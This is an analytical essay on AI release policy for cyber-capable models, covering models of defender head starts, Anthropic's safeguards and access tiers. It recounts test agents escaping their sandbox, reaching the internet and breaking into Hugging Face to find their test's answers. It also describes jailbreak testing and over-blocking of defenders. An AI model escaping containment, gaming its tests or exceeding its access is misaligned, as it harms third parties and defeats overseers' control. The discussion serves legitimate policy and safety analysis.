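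A count of all cyberattacks would be more useful, but it would also reflect wars, changes in ransom payments and better detection. Researchers would need to know which attackers used the model to isolate the effect of its release, and most victims cannot tell whether their attacker used it.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers, over a weekend in July. Hugging Face did not know at the time that the agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the tests in an isolated environment with some safeguards turned off to measure the models' full ability.

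There had been warnings. In May, agents working on separate tasks began leaving one another messages on an internal service that supplied them with software. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity, but the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents crashed the service by overloading it. The company blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

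The next day, agents exploited another flaw in the service and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of its infrastructure using login credentials left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They obtained internal data and more credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code.

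Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected the attack, shut the agents out and tried to work out what they had done. The company first sent the evidence to frontier models hosted by commercial providers. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

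Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open-weight model, to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The model helped the company do in hours what would usually take days. Because it ran on Hugging Face's own servers, the stolen credentials in the log stayed inside the company. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed the link publicly on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) called the breach the latest sign that capable models can pose serious risks even during testing for defensive purposes.

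A research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release carried out the main chain of break-ins. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the company sold, played a smaller part, but it ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have identified the activity as unsafe.

The intrusion is therefore poor evidence about commercial release, because no customer misused a product and refusing to sell GPT-5.6 Sol would not have stopped the prototype. It is better evidence about what these models can do, because the agents broke into a real company's systems while people were defending them, which shows that their skill was not limited to artificial tests. It also shows that a company can cause harm with a model it hasn't released, so a decision about release should not assume that internal use is safe.

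The investigation also provides evidence of how restrictions hinder defenders. The programmer Simon Willison called the incident "the strongest case yet" that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* notes that the attacking models had too few safeguards, while the models that Hugging Face tried first had too many.

This is a good argument for giving defenders access to a model that will examine an attack, but it does not settle whether that model should have open weights. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which might have helped just as much if Hugging Face had joined before the attack. With a hosted model, however, Hugging Face would still have had to send stolen credentials to another company. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers, but adds that its experience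 "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Few organisations have the staff and servers to follow that advice. The company that was attacked specialises in AI, yet it could not tell whose model was responsible until OpenAI confessed. Many ordinary victims will therefore not know that AI was involved at all.

### What experts expect

Where data are scarce, researchers can ask experts for their judgement. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert estimated the severity of those within their expertise.

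On average, the experts gave a 21% chance that weapons and cyberattacks involving AI would cause a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if companies and governments kept their existing practices. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the figure fell to 12%. "Catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to society on a similar scale.

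The financial threshold makes the 21% less alarming than it sounds. Anthropic puts the current cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, so an expert thinking mainly of financial losses did not have to expect anything close to a million deaths. Participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of far worse outcomes, with hundreds of millions of deaths, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues also caution that their figures summarise expert beliefs, not measured frequencies.

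The survey had no question about what would happen if companies stopped selling frontier models. The 21% includes attacks with open models, secret government systems and autonomous weapons, so it estimates total risk and does not show how much a company's next release would add. The fall from 21% to 12% does suggest that these experts think precautions would greatly reduce the risk, although they may have had different precautions in mind.

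The International AI Safety Report 2026 finds that criminals and state-backed hackers already use general-purpose AI, and that it is still uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. It gives no single probability. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may impose measures that prove useless if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

### Inferring safety from an absence of disasters

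Defenders of release can fairly point out that no AI-enabled catastrophe on the scale of a million deaths has happened. How reassuring this is depends on how likely such a catastrophe would have been by now if the danger were real.

Suppose a sceptic thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% a year. A pessimist accepts the panel's 21% over five years, which works out at about 4.6% a year. An undecided observer gives each view a 50% chance of being right and then sees a year with no catastrophe. The sceptic expected such a year with a probability of 99.9%, and the pessimist with a probability of 95.4%. The observer should now give the sceptic's view a probability of

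0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 0.954) ≈ 51%.

After five quiet years the figure would be 56%. It would take about 50 quiet years for the sceptic's view to become ten times as likely as the pessimist's. Yet for a catastrophe that would kill a million people, the sceptic would expect an average of 1,000 deaths a year and the pessimist 46,000.

The calculation assumes that the yearly chance of a disaster stays the same, which makes the years without one look more informative than they are. Companies replace their models every few months, and a lack of disasters under weak models is poor evidence about the risk from stronger ones. Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model on general sale, had been available for only about six months by December 2026.

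Smaller attacks are a better guide than catastrophes because they are common enough to count. If public models were making break-ins much easier, hospitals and insurers should see more ransom demands well before anyone causes a catastrophe. A year without an increase would be evidence that the models were not helping hackers much, provided that victims reported attacks reliably and defences had not improved at the same time. Biological attacks provide no comparable warning because they are so rare that their frequency could double without anyone noticing for decades.

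## Whom does withholding a model delay?

Withholding a model delays only the people who have no other way to get an equivalent. A foreign intelligence agency usually has several other ways, but a volunteer who maintains widely used open-source software often has none. If the agency finds a substitute in 8 months and the volunteer needs 16, the agency has 8 months to search the volunteer's code for flaws with a tool the volunteer lacks.

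Commey builds a welfare model, which adds up benefits and harms across society, around this possibility. This does not mean the company should release the AI model, because a release also helps people who had no other way to get it and want to do harm.

### Earlier work on when to disclose

Computer security researchers faced a similar choice long before AI developers did. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can publish it at once, which helps attackers, or tell only the vendor, who may then ignore it. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) studies a middle course, in which a coordinator gives the vendor a fixed period before publishing the flaw. The best deadline leaves enough time to write a patch but still makes the vendor hurry, and the industry settled on 90 days.

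Those 90 days protect users only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security expert Himanshu Anand argues that this is no longer a safe assumption because language models let many people find the same flaw. Secrecy matters less if attackers can easily find flaws themselves. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models vendors, users and a hacker, and finds that disclosing a flaw can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for flaws with little effort.

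*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) extends the question to AI research. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe call the students' point "counterfactual possession", meaning that an attacker would have got the knowledge anyway. They add that an attacker must also be able to use published knowledge. Publication therefore most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Ready-made tools widen the zone to include people with very little skill.

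Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the lessons of software disclosure carry over to AI. A vendor can often patch a program within weeks and send the patch to every user, but there is no similar fix for people's habit of trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which criminals had already exploited with synthetic speech. This objection is weaker for models that find software flaws, since those flaws can be patched, but it applies strongly to biology.

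### The groups and the policies

Commey's model has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states, organised criminals and well-funded competitors, can look for substitutes. Opportunistic attackers misuse a model mainly when it is easy to get. Defenders are spread across many organisations, many of which have little money.

A group's acquisition rate, *λ*, is how quickly it finds an adequate substitute. A rate of 2 a year means an average wait of six months. The rate is the sum of the rates for each separate route to a substitute. If theft and a rival's release would each take a year on average, a group that can use whichever comes first waits six months on average.

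| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value | What the value implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *λ* for sophisticated adversaries | Rate of finding a substitute | 0.95 a year | Average wait of 1.05 years |
| *λ* for defenders | Rate of finding a substitute | 0.70 a year | Average wait of 1.43 years |
| *μ* | Rate at which selected defenders turn early access into working protection | 2.5 a year | Average of about five months |
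| *ρ* | Discount rate | 0.35 a year | An effect a year away counts about 70% as much as one today |
| *q* | Usefulness of the model to a group | 1.10 for adversaries, 0.95 for defenders | Slightly more useful for attack |
| *τ* | Length of the defenders' head start | Up to 2 years | The simulation picks the best length |

Commey chose these values to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data.

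The model compares four policies:

- **Controlled access:** the provider keeps the model on its own servers or limits who can use it.
- **A defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model for a period *τ*, after which the company publishes the weights with safeguards.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the company publishes the weights at once, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
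- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the company publishes the weights at once with few safeguards.

Three of these policies end with open weights, and none separately represents the sale of hosted access to the general public. In the baseline, controlled access reaches less than a fifth as many defenders as open weights do. A public service such as Fable 5 would reach many more than that, so the results apply more to publishing weights than to selling hosted access.

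### Access under restriction

Suppose a company withholds its model and a group finds a substitute after *T* years. The group can use the substitute from then on, but later use counts for less because of the discount rate, *ρ*. Its total access, in discounted years, is *e*^(−*ρT*) ÷ *ρ*, where *e* is about 2.718. If *ρ* is 0.35, a group that had the capability from the start would have 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.86, discounted years of access.

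Nobody knows *T* in advance, so Commey averages over all possible waits. If the rate stays constant, the average of *e*^(−*ρT*) is *λ* ÷ (*λ* + *ρ*), which gives a discounted access of

*A* = *λ* ÷ (*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)).

For the adversaries this is 0.95 ÷ (0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09 years. For the defenders it is 0.70 ÷ (0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90 years. Restriction therefore gives the adversaries an advantage of a little over two months. The group with the higher rate always has the advantage on average, although with these rates the defenders would still find a substitute first about 42% of the time.

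Restriction can be justified even if it gives adversaries an advantage. Compared with immediate release, it deprives adversaries of about 0.77 discounted years of access and defenders of about 0.95. If the model is equally useful to both, restriction does more good than harm when a year of adversary access causes more than about 1.24 times as much harm as a year of defender access prevents. This calculation leaves out opportunistic attackers, who strengthen the case for restriction, and the other benefits of wide access, which weaken it.

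The case for restriction weakens as adversaries find substitutes faster, because restriction then delays them less. In a simplified version of the model, Commey shows that there can be a single acquisition rate above which open release becomes the better policy. If casual misuse would be severe enough, no such rate exists, and restriction is better even when sophisticated adversaries find substitutes immediately.

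### What a release adds

Someone planning for a particular date needs to know how much a release will have changed by then. Under restriction, the chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*). Immediate release gives the model to everyone, so on average it adds

*q* × *e*^(−*λt*)

to what the group can do at that date. After one year, there is a 39% chance that the adversaries would still have had no substitute and a 50% chance that the defenders would have had none. With the baseline values for usefulness, release adds 0.43 to the adversaries and 0.47 to the defenders. For dates less than about seven months away the order reverses, because the model is slightly more useful to adversaries and neither group has had much time to find a substitute.

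Opportunistic attackers gain the most from a release because they have the fewest alternatives. If their acquisition rate is 0.05 a year, they would have a 95% chance of still lacking the capability after one year without a release, so release adds nearly the full uplift. The argument that foreign states will get the capability anyway does not apply to these attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly warned against judging a publication only by its effect on the most capable wrongdoers.

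A rate near zero is hard to defend for long, though. The rate for sophisticated adversaries includes rivals' releases, and anyone can download open weights. Once a comparable open model is available and cheap to run, opportunistic attackers also have a substitute, so withholding delays them only until then.

Defenders can sometimes find substitutes faster than attackers. If the defenders' rate is 1.5 and the attackers' is 0.2, release adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers as to the defenders after one year. This is plausible when the main defenders are large technology companies with their own AI researchers and the attackers are a small group without any.

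A state may also have the capability already. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, reports that most assessments expect China to match the new hacking models in slightly less than a year, if it has not already done so. If China already has such a model, an American company does not delay China by withholding its own, though the company might still be right to withhold it because of what other attackers would do with it.

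### Can defenders finish in time?

Helen Toner's "adaptation buffer" depends on defenders making use of the time before a capability spreads. Commey calculates the chance that they do. Selected defenders have to put working protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the company releases the model to everyone. The chance of this is

*μ* ÷ (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)),

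where *λ* is the adversaries' rate. The first part is the chance that the defenders would win the race if it could go on forever. The second is the chance that one side finishes before the window closes.

| Defenders' rate *μ* | Adversaries' rate *λ* | Length of window | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 63 days | 32.5% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 1 year | 70% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | No limit | 72% |
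| 0.5 | 4 | 1 year | 11% |
| 0.5 | 4 | No limit | 11% |

The 63-day window runs from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the public launch of Fable 5. For the faster defenders, extending it to a year more than doubles the chance of success, but a second year adds very little. For the slower defenders, even an unlimited window is nearly useless, because they need two years on average and the adversaries need three months. These defenders need help installing protection more than they need a longer window.

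Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about head starts in *The Oracle's Gambit*. In their game, a laboratory chooses how long to reserve a new model for defenders, and then a defender and an attacker race in weekly turns. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it.

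Their estimates for each step imply that an attacker with Mythos Preview needs about 7 weeks on average to produce an exploit, while a defender with the same model needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch. An attacker with only the older Claude Opus 4.6 needs nearly 12 weeks, so the defender is faster on average if only the defender has Mythos Preview. With two flaws, the best period of defender-only access was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 under immediate public release. With one flaw, the best period was about 12 weeks.

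Landolt and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot get the better model, or a similar one, until the laboratory releases it. Commey drops that assumption, which makes a large difference. Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, so attackers could catch up before a 24-week window ended. The success rates were also estimated rather than measured. Five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different security expert, produced the estimates from benchmark results and other evidence.

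Both models also simplify who the defenders are. Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon argue that hospitals, utilities and port authorities often lack the staff and money to turn access to an AI model into protection. In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), they compare a head start wasted by defenders to China's Covid-19 lockdowns, which kept the virus out for two years. Too few elderly people got vaccinated in that time, and many died when the restrictions ended.

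Early access for a few large firms can still protect many people. The launch partners of Project Glasswing include 12 major technology companies, and when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the fix protects every hospital that installs the update. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* recognises this benefit but notes that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seem less involved. Software that only a water company uses may therefore get no attention during the early-access period.

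### What the simulation found

With the baseline values, the best policy was a defender-first window of 1.72 years, which scored −1.07 on Commey's scale of social welfare. Immediate release of open weights with safeguards scored −1.11, controlled access −1.46, and minimally restricted weights −1.96. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

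Commey then varied 13 inputs at once, including the acquisition rates, the amount of casual misuse and the penalty for being unable to recall weights. Commey ran the simulation on 2,048 combinations spread across a reference range for each input, and on another 2,048 across a wider range.

| Policy | Share of settings in which it was best, reference range | Wider range |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
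| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

In a third run with narrower ranges, controlled access was best in only 7.7% of the settings and minimally restricted weights in 0.5%. The share for controlled access varied by a factor of four depending on which values Commey considered worth trying. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of the reference settings, but neither this share nor the others are probabilities, because nobody knows which settings resemble the real world.

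The simulation is more useful for showing which inputs matter. The number of opportunistic attackers a release would enable mattered more than how soon a state would catch up. Controlled access came out best in 2.5% of settings in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse and 38.2% in the highest. Its share fell from 25.3% in the quarter where adversaries found substitutes most slowly to 12.9% in the quarter where they did so fastest. The size of the other benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, also mattered more than how soon a state would catch up. As those benefits grew, the share fell from 31.5% to 6.5%.

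Safeguarded open weights did best when many independent defenders added protection that a few selected ones could not. The share for safeguarded open weights rose from 26.8% to 60.4% as this effect grew stronger. Someone who favours open weights on security grounds therefore needs evidence both that the extra users will fix things and that adversaries already have alternatives.

### What nobody has measured

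Commey lists six quantities that a real decision would need and that nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute by any route;
- how long different defenders take to get one that they can legally use, and at what cost;
- how long it takes to turn access into working protection;
- how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
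- how much protection wider participation adds, and how the cost of attack compares with the cost of defence;
- how often providers' safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems.

Some evidence from Project Glasswing supports very different estimates of the speed of protection. Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, which would make *μ* about 26 a year, but that average leaves out the flaws they hadn't fixed. By November they had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. If the average report had been waiting three months by then, *μ* would be about 0.5. With adversaries at the baseline rate, a one-year window has a 96% chance of succeeding under the first estimate and a 26% chance under the second.

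The higher estimate is more plausible for large companies working on their own code. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. The lower estimate fits overworked volunteer maintainers better. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, is suspicious of the data because so few of the flaws had been patched, and criticises Anthropic for refusing to release details. Even a complete record of patches would overstate *μ*, because a fix doesn't protect users until they install it.

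The evidence on adversaries is no better. If China needs slightly less than a year, its rate is slightly above 1, close to Commey's baseline. The four-to-seven-month lag of open models would suggest a rate between 1.7 and 3 for an adversary that relies on them, but that lag is only a rough guide to how long a particular adversary has to wait.

### Testing the assumptions

Commey's model assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes at unrelated times. But an open release gives both groups a substitute on the same day. Suppose such releases account for 0.6 of each group's yearly rate of finding substitutes. The average waits stay the same, but the chance that after one year the adversaries have a substitute and the defenders do not falls from 30% to 15%. Large gaps do disproportionate harm in the model, so assuming independence makes restriction look worse than it is.

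The assumption can also make a defender-first window look better than it is. Commey leaves out leaks from the selected defenders, although the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model may well have come from one of the researchers Meta gave it to. Adding defenders protects more systems but also gives adversaries more people to steal from.

Commey counts a rival's future release as one way adversaries could obtain a comparable model. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the argument that someone else will publish soon, and ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. Under their rule, companies cannot excuse their releases by pointing to one another's. A company that cannot influence its rivals needs Commey's calculation to predict what its restraint would achieve. A government that can bind every laboratory should not treat their releases as given, because it can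 restrict them and so reduce the rate at which adversaries obtain comparable models.

If adversaries find substitutes at a constant rate, an adversary who still lacks one is as likely to find it in the first week as in the fiftieth. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes a different pattern, in which the largest investors reach a capability first and others follow as the cost falls. Substitutes are then rare at first and common later, which makes an early head start more valuable. Suppose adversaries wait six months on average for a substitute and defenders have the baseline deployment rate. A six-month window succeeds 50% of the time if the adversaries' rate is constant, but 71% of the time if they all depend on an open model that arrives after exactly six months.

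Assuming constant rates also overstates the benefit of short windows, because it allows some defenders to finish on the first day. If every organisation needed exactly 146 days, the same average as in the baseline, a 63-day window would never succeed, compared with 32.5% of the time in the baseline. A one-year window's chance of success would fall only from 70% to 68%. The figure for 63 days is therefore much less reliable than the figure for a year.

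Commey represents the danger of being unable to recall published weights as a single fixed cost, which the baseline sets at 0.38 for safeguarded open weights. Raising it to 0.73 would be enough to rank controlled access above immediate safeguarded release. If the cost stands for a probability multiplied by a loss, roughly doubling the probability would be enough to change the ranking, and experts' estimates of catastrophic risk differ by far more than a factor of two.

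Treating the loss from catastrophe as fixed also leaves out the main reason to prepare, which is to make catastrophe less likely. In the model, a 1.72-year window reduces that loss by about 45%, but only because the discount rate makes later losses count for less. If that loss were not discounted, the window's score would fall from −1.07 to about −1.24, behind immediate safeguarded release. A more realistic model would let the probability of catastrophe fall as hospitals update their software or governments stockpile vaccines, and rise if they wasted the time and stronger models arrived.

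## Can restricted access and safeguards make a release safe enough?

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2. In February it published only the smallest version, less than a tenth the size of the full model. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. The nine-month delay gave outside researchers time to study how convincing readers found the text and how well software could detect it. By the end, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but nobody could tell whether the delay had prevented any harm or whether the model had never been very dangerous. OpenAI also could not reverse any of the stages, because it had published the model's weights.

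### From Glasswing to public sale

Seven years later Anthropic staged the release of a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and kept the weights on its own servers. Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April 2026, let partners use the model to find flaws in their own and open-source software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

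Anthropic did not plan to sell Mythos Preview to the public. It hoped to sell models of the same class eventually, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try new safeguards first on a less capable Opus model. It did not say when it would sell such models or what test results the safeguards would have to achieve first.

In early June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

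On 9 June Anthropic released one new model as two products. Fable 5 went on sale to everyone, with safeguards. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners without the cybersecurity safeguards, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. An American government order led Anthropic to suspend both later that month, but Fable has otherwise been on general sale since its release. In October the company opened a tiered programme through which security teams could apply for fewer restrictions. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the same arrangement, with one underlying model, a public version with strong safeguards and a version for organisations that apply.

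### How Fable's safeguards work

Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check a conversation for signs of misuse. Suppose Fable helps a programmer speed up a company's database. If the programmer then asks for an exploit against the same database, a classifier stops Fable from answering and the request goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The programmer sees a notice of the switch. Opus can still help with harmless requests that the classifier caught by mistake, but Axios reported that it lacks the reasoning ability to complete the dangerous ones. At launch, Anthropic said that less than 5% of sessions involved any rerouting.

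The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. For cybersecurity, Anthropic later published the four categories into which they sort requests.

| Category | Examples | Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-ins to test a client's defences, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better control who is asking |
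| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, investigating an attack | Allow; a block is a mistake |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for blocking requests that are probably harmless so that fewer disguised attacks get through. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Even an accurate classifier blocks many honest people, because attackers are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 malicious ones and almost 100,000 harmless ones.

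Anthropic at first sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. For earlier models, it had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It widened the block because it worried about well-resourced attackers and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed AI models built for proteins at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy depends on such viruses, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's own tests found the model could give "significant uplift" to someone trying to make biological weapons.

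If American security agencies are right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Fable 5, the distillation classifier did not work well. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a further measure, at first only for new accounts, to block one publicly known way of extracting the model's reasoning.

Anthropic also planned to weaken Fable's help with some work on frontier AI development without telling users. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that the company dropped the secrecy within 48 hours of a strong public reaction. Hiding a safeguard gives attackers less information about how to get around it, but it also means honest customers can't tell whether a poor answer was deliberately weakened.

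Classifiers can miss an attack that someone spreads over many requests. Anthropic therefore began keeping all traffic to Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time a person looked at it.

The company soon relaxed this rule after customers complained. Eligible businesses could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention while Anthropic finished a system that stores the records on the customer's own cloud servers. Automated monitoring continues under that system, but by default the customer's staff review whatever it flags. That should work if an outsider has stolen an employee's account, but it works much less well if the customer is the attacker.

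### What the tests found

Before the June launch, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for breaking the classifiers. It was most worried about a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a range of harmful tasks. Anthropic reported that nobody found one in over 1,000 hours of testing. Outside specialists also failed to find one for long hacking tasks, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

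Another outside partner sent Fable single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits or evading defences. Fable complied with none of them, even when the partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. In Anthropic's own tests of hacking skill, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress, but nobody was trying to evade them. Fable also resisted an automated attacker better than Anthropic's earlier public models did. The attacker kept trying for 400 turns, starting again whenever Fable blocked it. Most tasks in that test were simple, and the company had not yet seen a bypass succeed on more complex and realistic ones.

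A thousand hours of testing by volunteers without a universal jailbreak cannot rule out that a well-staffed criminal group would find one in about a week, especially if its members were more skilled than the volunteers. If skilled attackers needed 333 hours on average to find one, a 1,000-hour search would still fail about 5% of the time, and ten people working full-time put in 400 hours a week. The test is more reassuring about casual attackers, who would probably give up much sooner.

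Testers can also find smaller bypasses that unlock one task or a few. The trade publication CyberScoop noted that Anthropic did not specify at launch whether anyone had found any of these. Within days, outside researchers reported a limited bypass, and their report prompted the government's order. Anthropic trained another classifier that blocked this technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests in routine coding. Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot prevent every bypass. It aims to make them take so much time and effort to find that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them widely.

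Anthropic and its partners drafted a five-level severity scale to decide which bypasses are urgent. A bypass scores higher the further it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, the more kinds of attack it works for, the less effort it requires and the easier it is to find. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, regardless of the other three factors.

This is a measure of marginal risk, so the baseline problem applies here too. Once rivals sell equally capable models without good safeguards, a bypass that would have been critical in June might get the lowest rating, even though the attacks it allowed would do no less damage. Anthropic later wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical-severity" bypass of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, but that statement covered only the most severe kind.

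### Harmless requests

The 5% figure is an average over all Fable users. A novelist might never have seen a reroute, while a biology student in June would have seen one for almost every question about the subject. According to Constantin, some users' sessions stopped mid-task. In August Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's rules, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported about 85% fewer reroutes for biology. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results now mostly got through, but research questions still went to Opus.

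Anthropic reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its programming tool with Fable 5.1. Part of this drop came from a policy change that let Fable look for software flaws, though still not write exploits for them. The change may have been sensible, since defenders need to find flaws before they can repair them, but it means the 60% figure does not show how much better the classifiers had become at distinguishing defenders from attackers.

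A mistaken block does the most harm during an attack, as when hosted models refused to examine the evidence from the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic lists investigating an attack as a benign use that Fable should allow. Whether Fable allows it in practice depends on how the classifier handles a file full of real attack commands.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of new models, defends the cautious settings in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argues that customers were never going to get Mythos without safeguards, so they should compare Fable with Opus. A customer who gets Opus instead of Fable 5% of the time is better off than one who always gets Opus. This is a good answer to most complaints about Fable, but it does not help a small security firm whose larger competitor has Mythos.

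### Who gets the version with fewer restrictions

At first, most organisations had no formal way to apply for access to Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. The October programme replaced lobbying with published requirements. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, each with access to Mythos and less capable models.

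| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but running late |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

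Glasswing members moved into the Specialized tier, where the US government helps Anthropic review each application. All three tiers prohibit extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage.

An individual applicant has to show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm that wants Red Team access can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. These checks would have hindered the spies who told Claude in 2025 that they worked for a security company. But they are much better at establishing who an applicant is than what the applicant intends, and the wrong person can still gain access to an honest employee's account. Anthropic therefore also requires security measures such as replacing access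 keys frequently, although it relies on organisations to attest that they have these measures in place.

The programme's rules include no error rates for the vetting. Suppose 20,000 people apply, of whom 20 are attackers and the rest are defenders, and the checks catch 90% of the attackers and wrongly refuse 5% of the defenders. The programme would then admit two attackers and refuse 999 defenders. An attacker might do little with Defense access, but one with Red Team access would have a model that writes exploits. Stricter checks would keep out more attackers but also more defenders.

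Access depends partly on the applicant's size. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, and large companies can more easily supply the certificates and audit reports that the middle tier requires. A security firm also needs separate approval for each service it offers to clients, so a hospital without its own security staff depends on whether the firm it hires has approval. Price has become less of an obstacle. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, about a third of what Glasswing partners would have paid for Mythos Preview.

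Access has depended more on an applicant's country than on its security expertise. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only certain American organisations could use it, and the company was still working with the American government to extend access. A Polish water company with excellent security staff could not get it, however strong its application. For anyone worried about rival states, excluding foreign organisations is part of the restriction's purpose, but it leaves allies' hospitals and power grids exposed to the same attackers. A user quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic spent months saying Mythos was too dangerous to release* called the arrangement a "preview of AI inequality".

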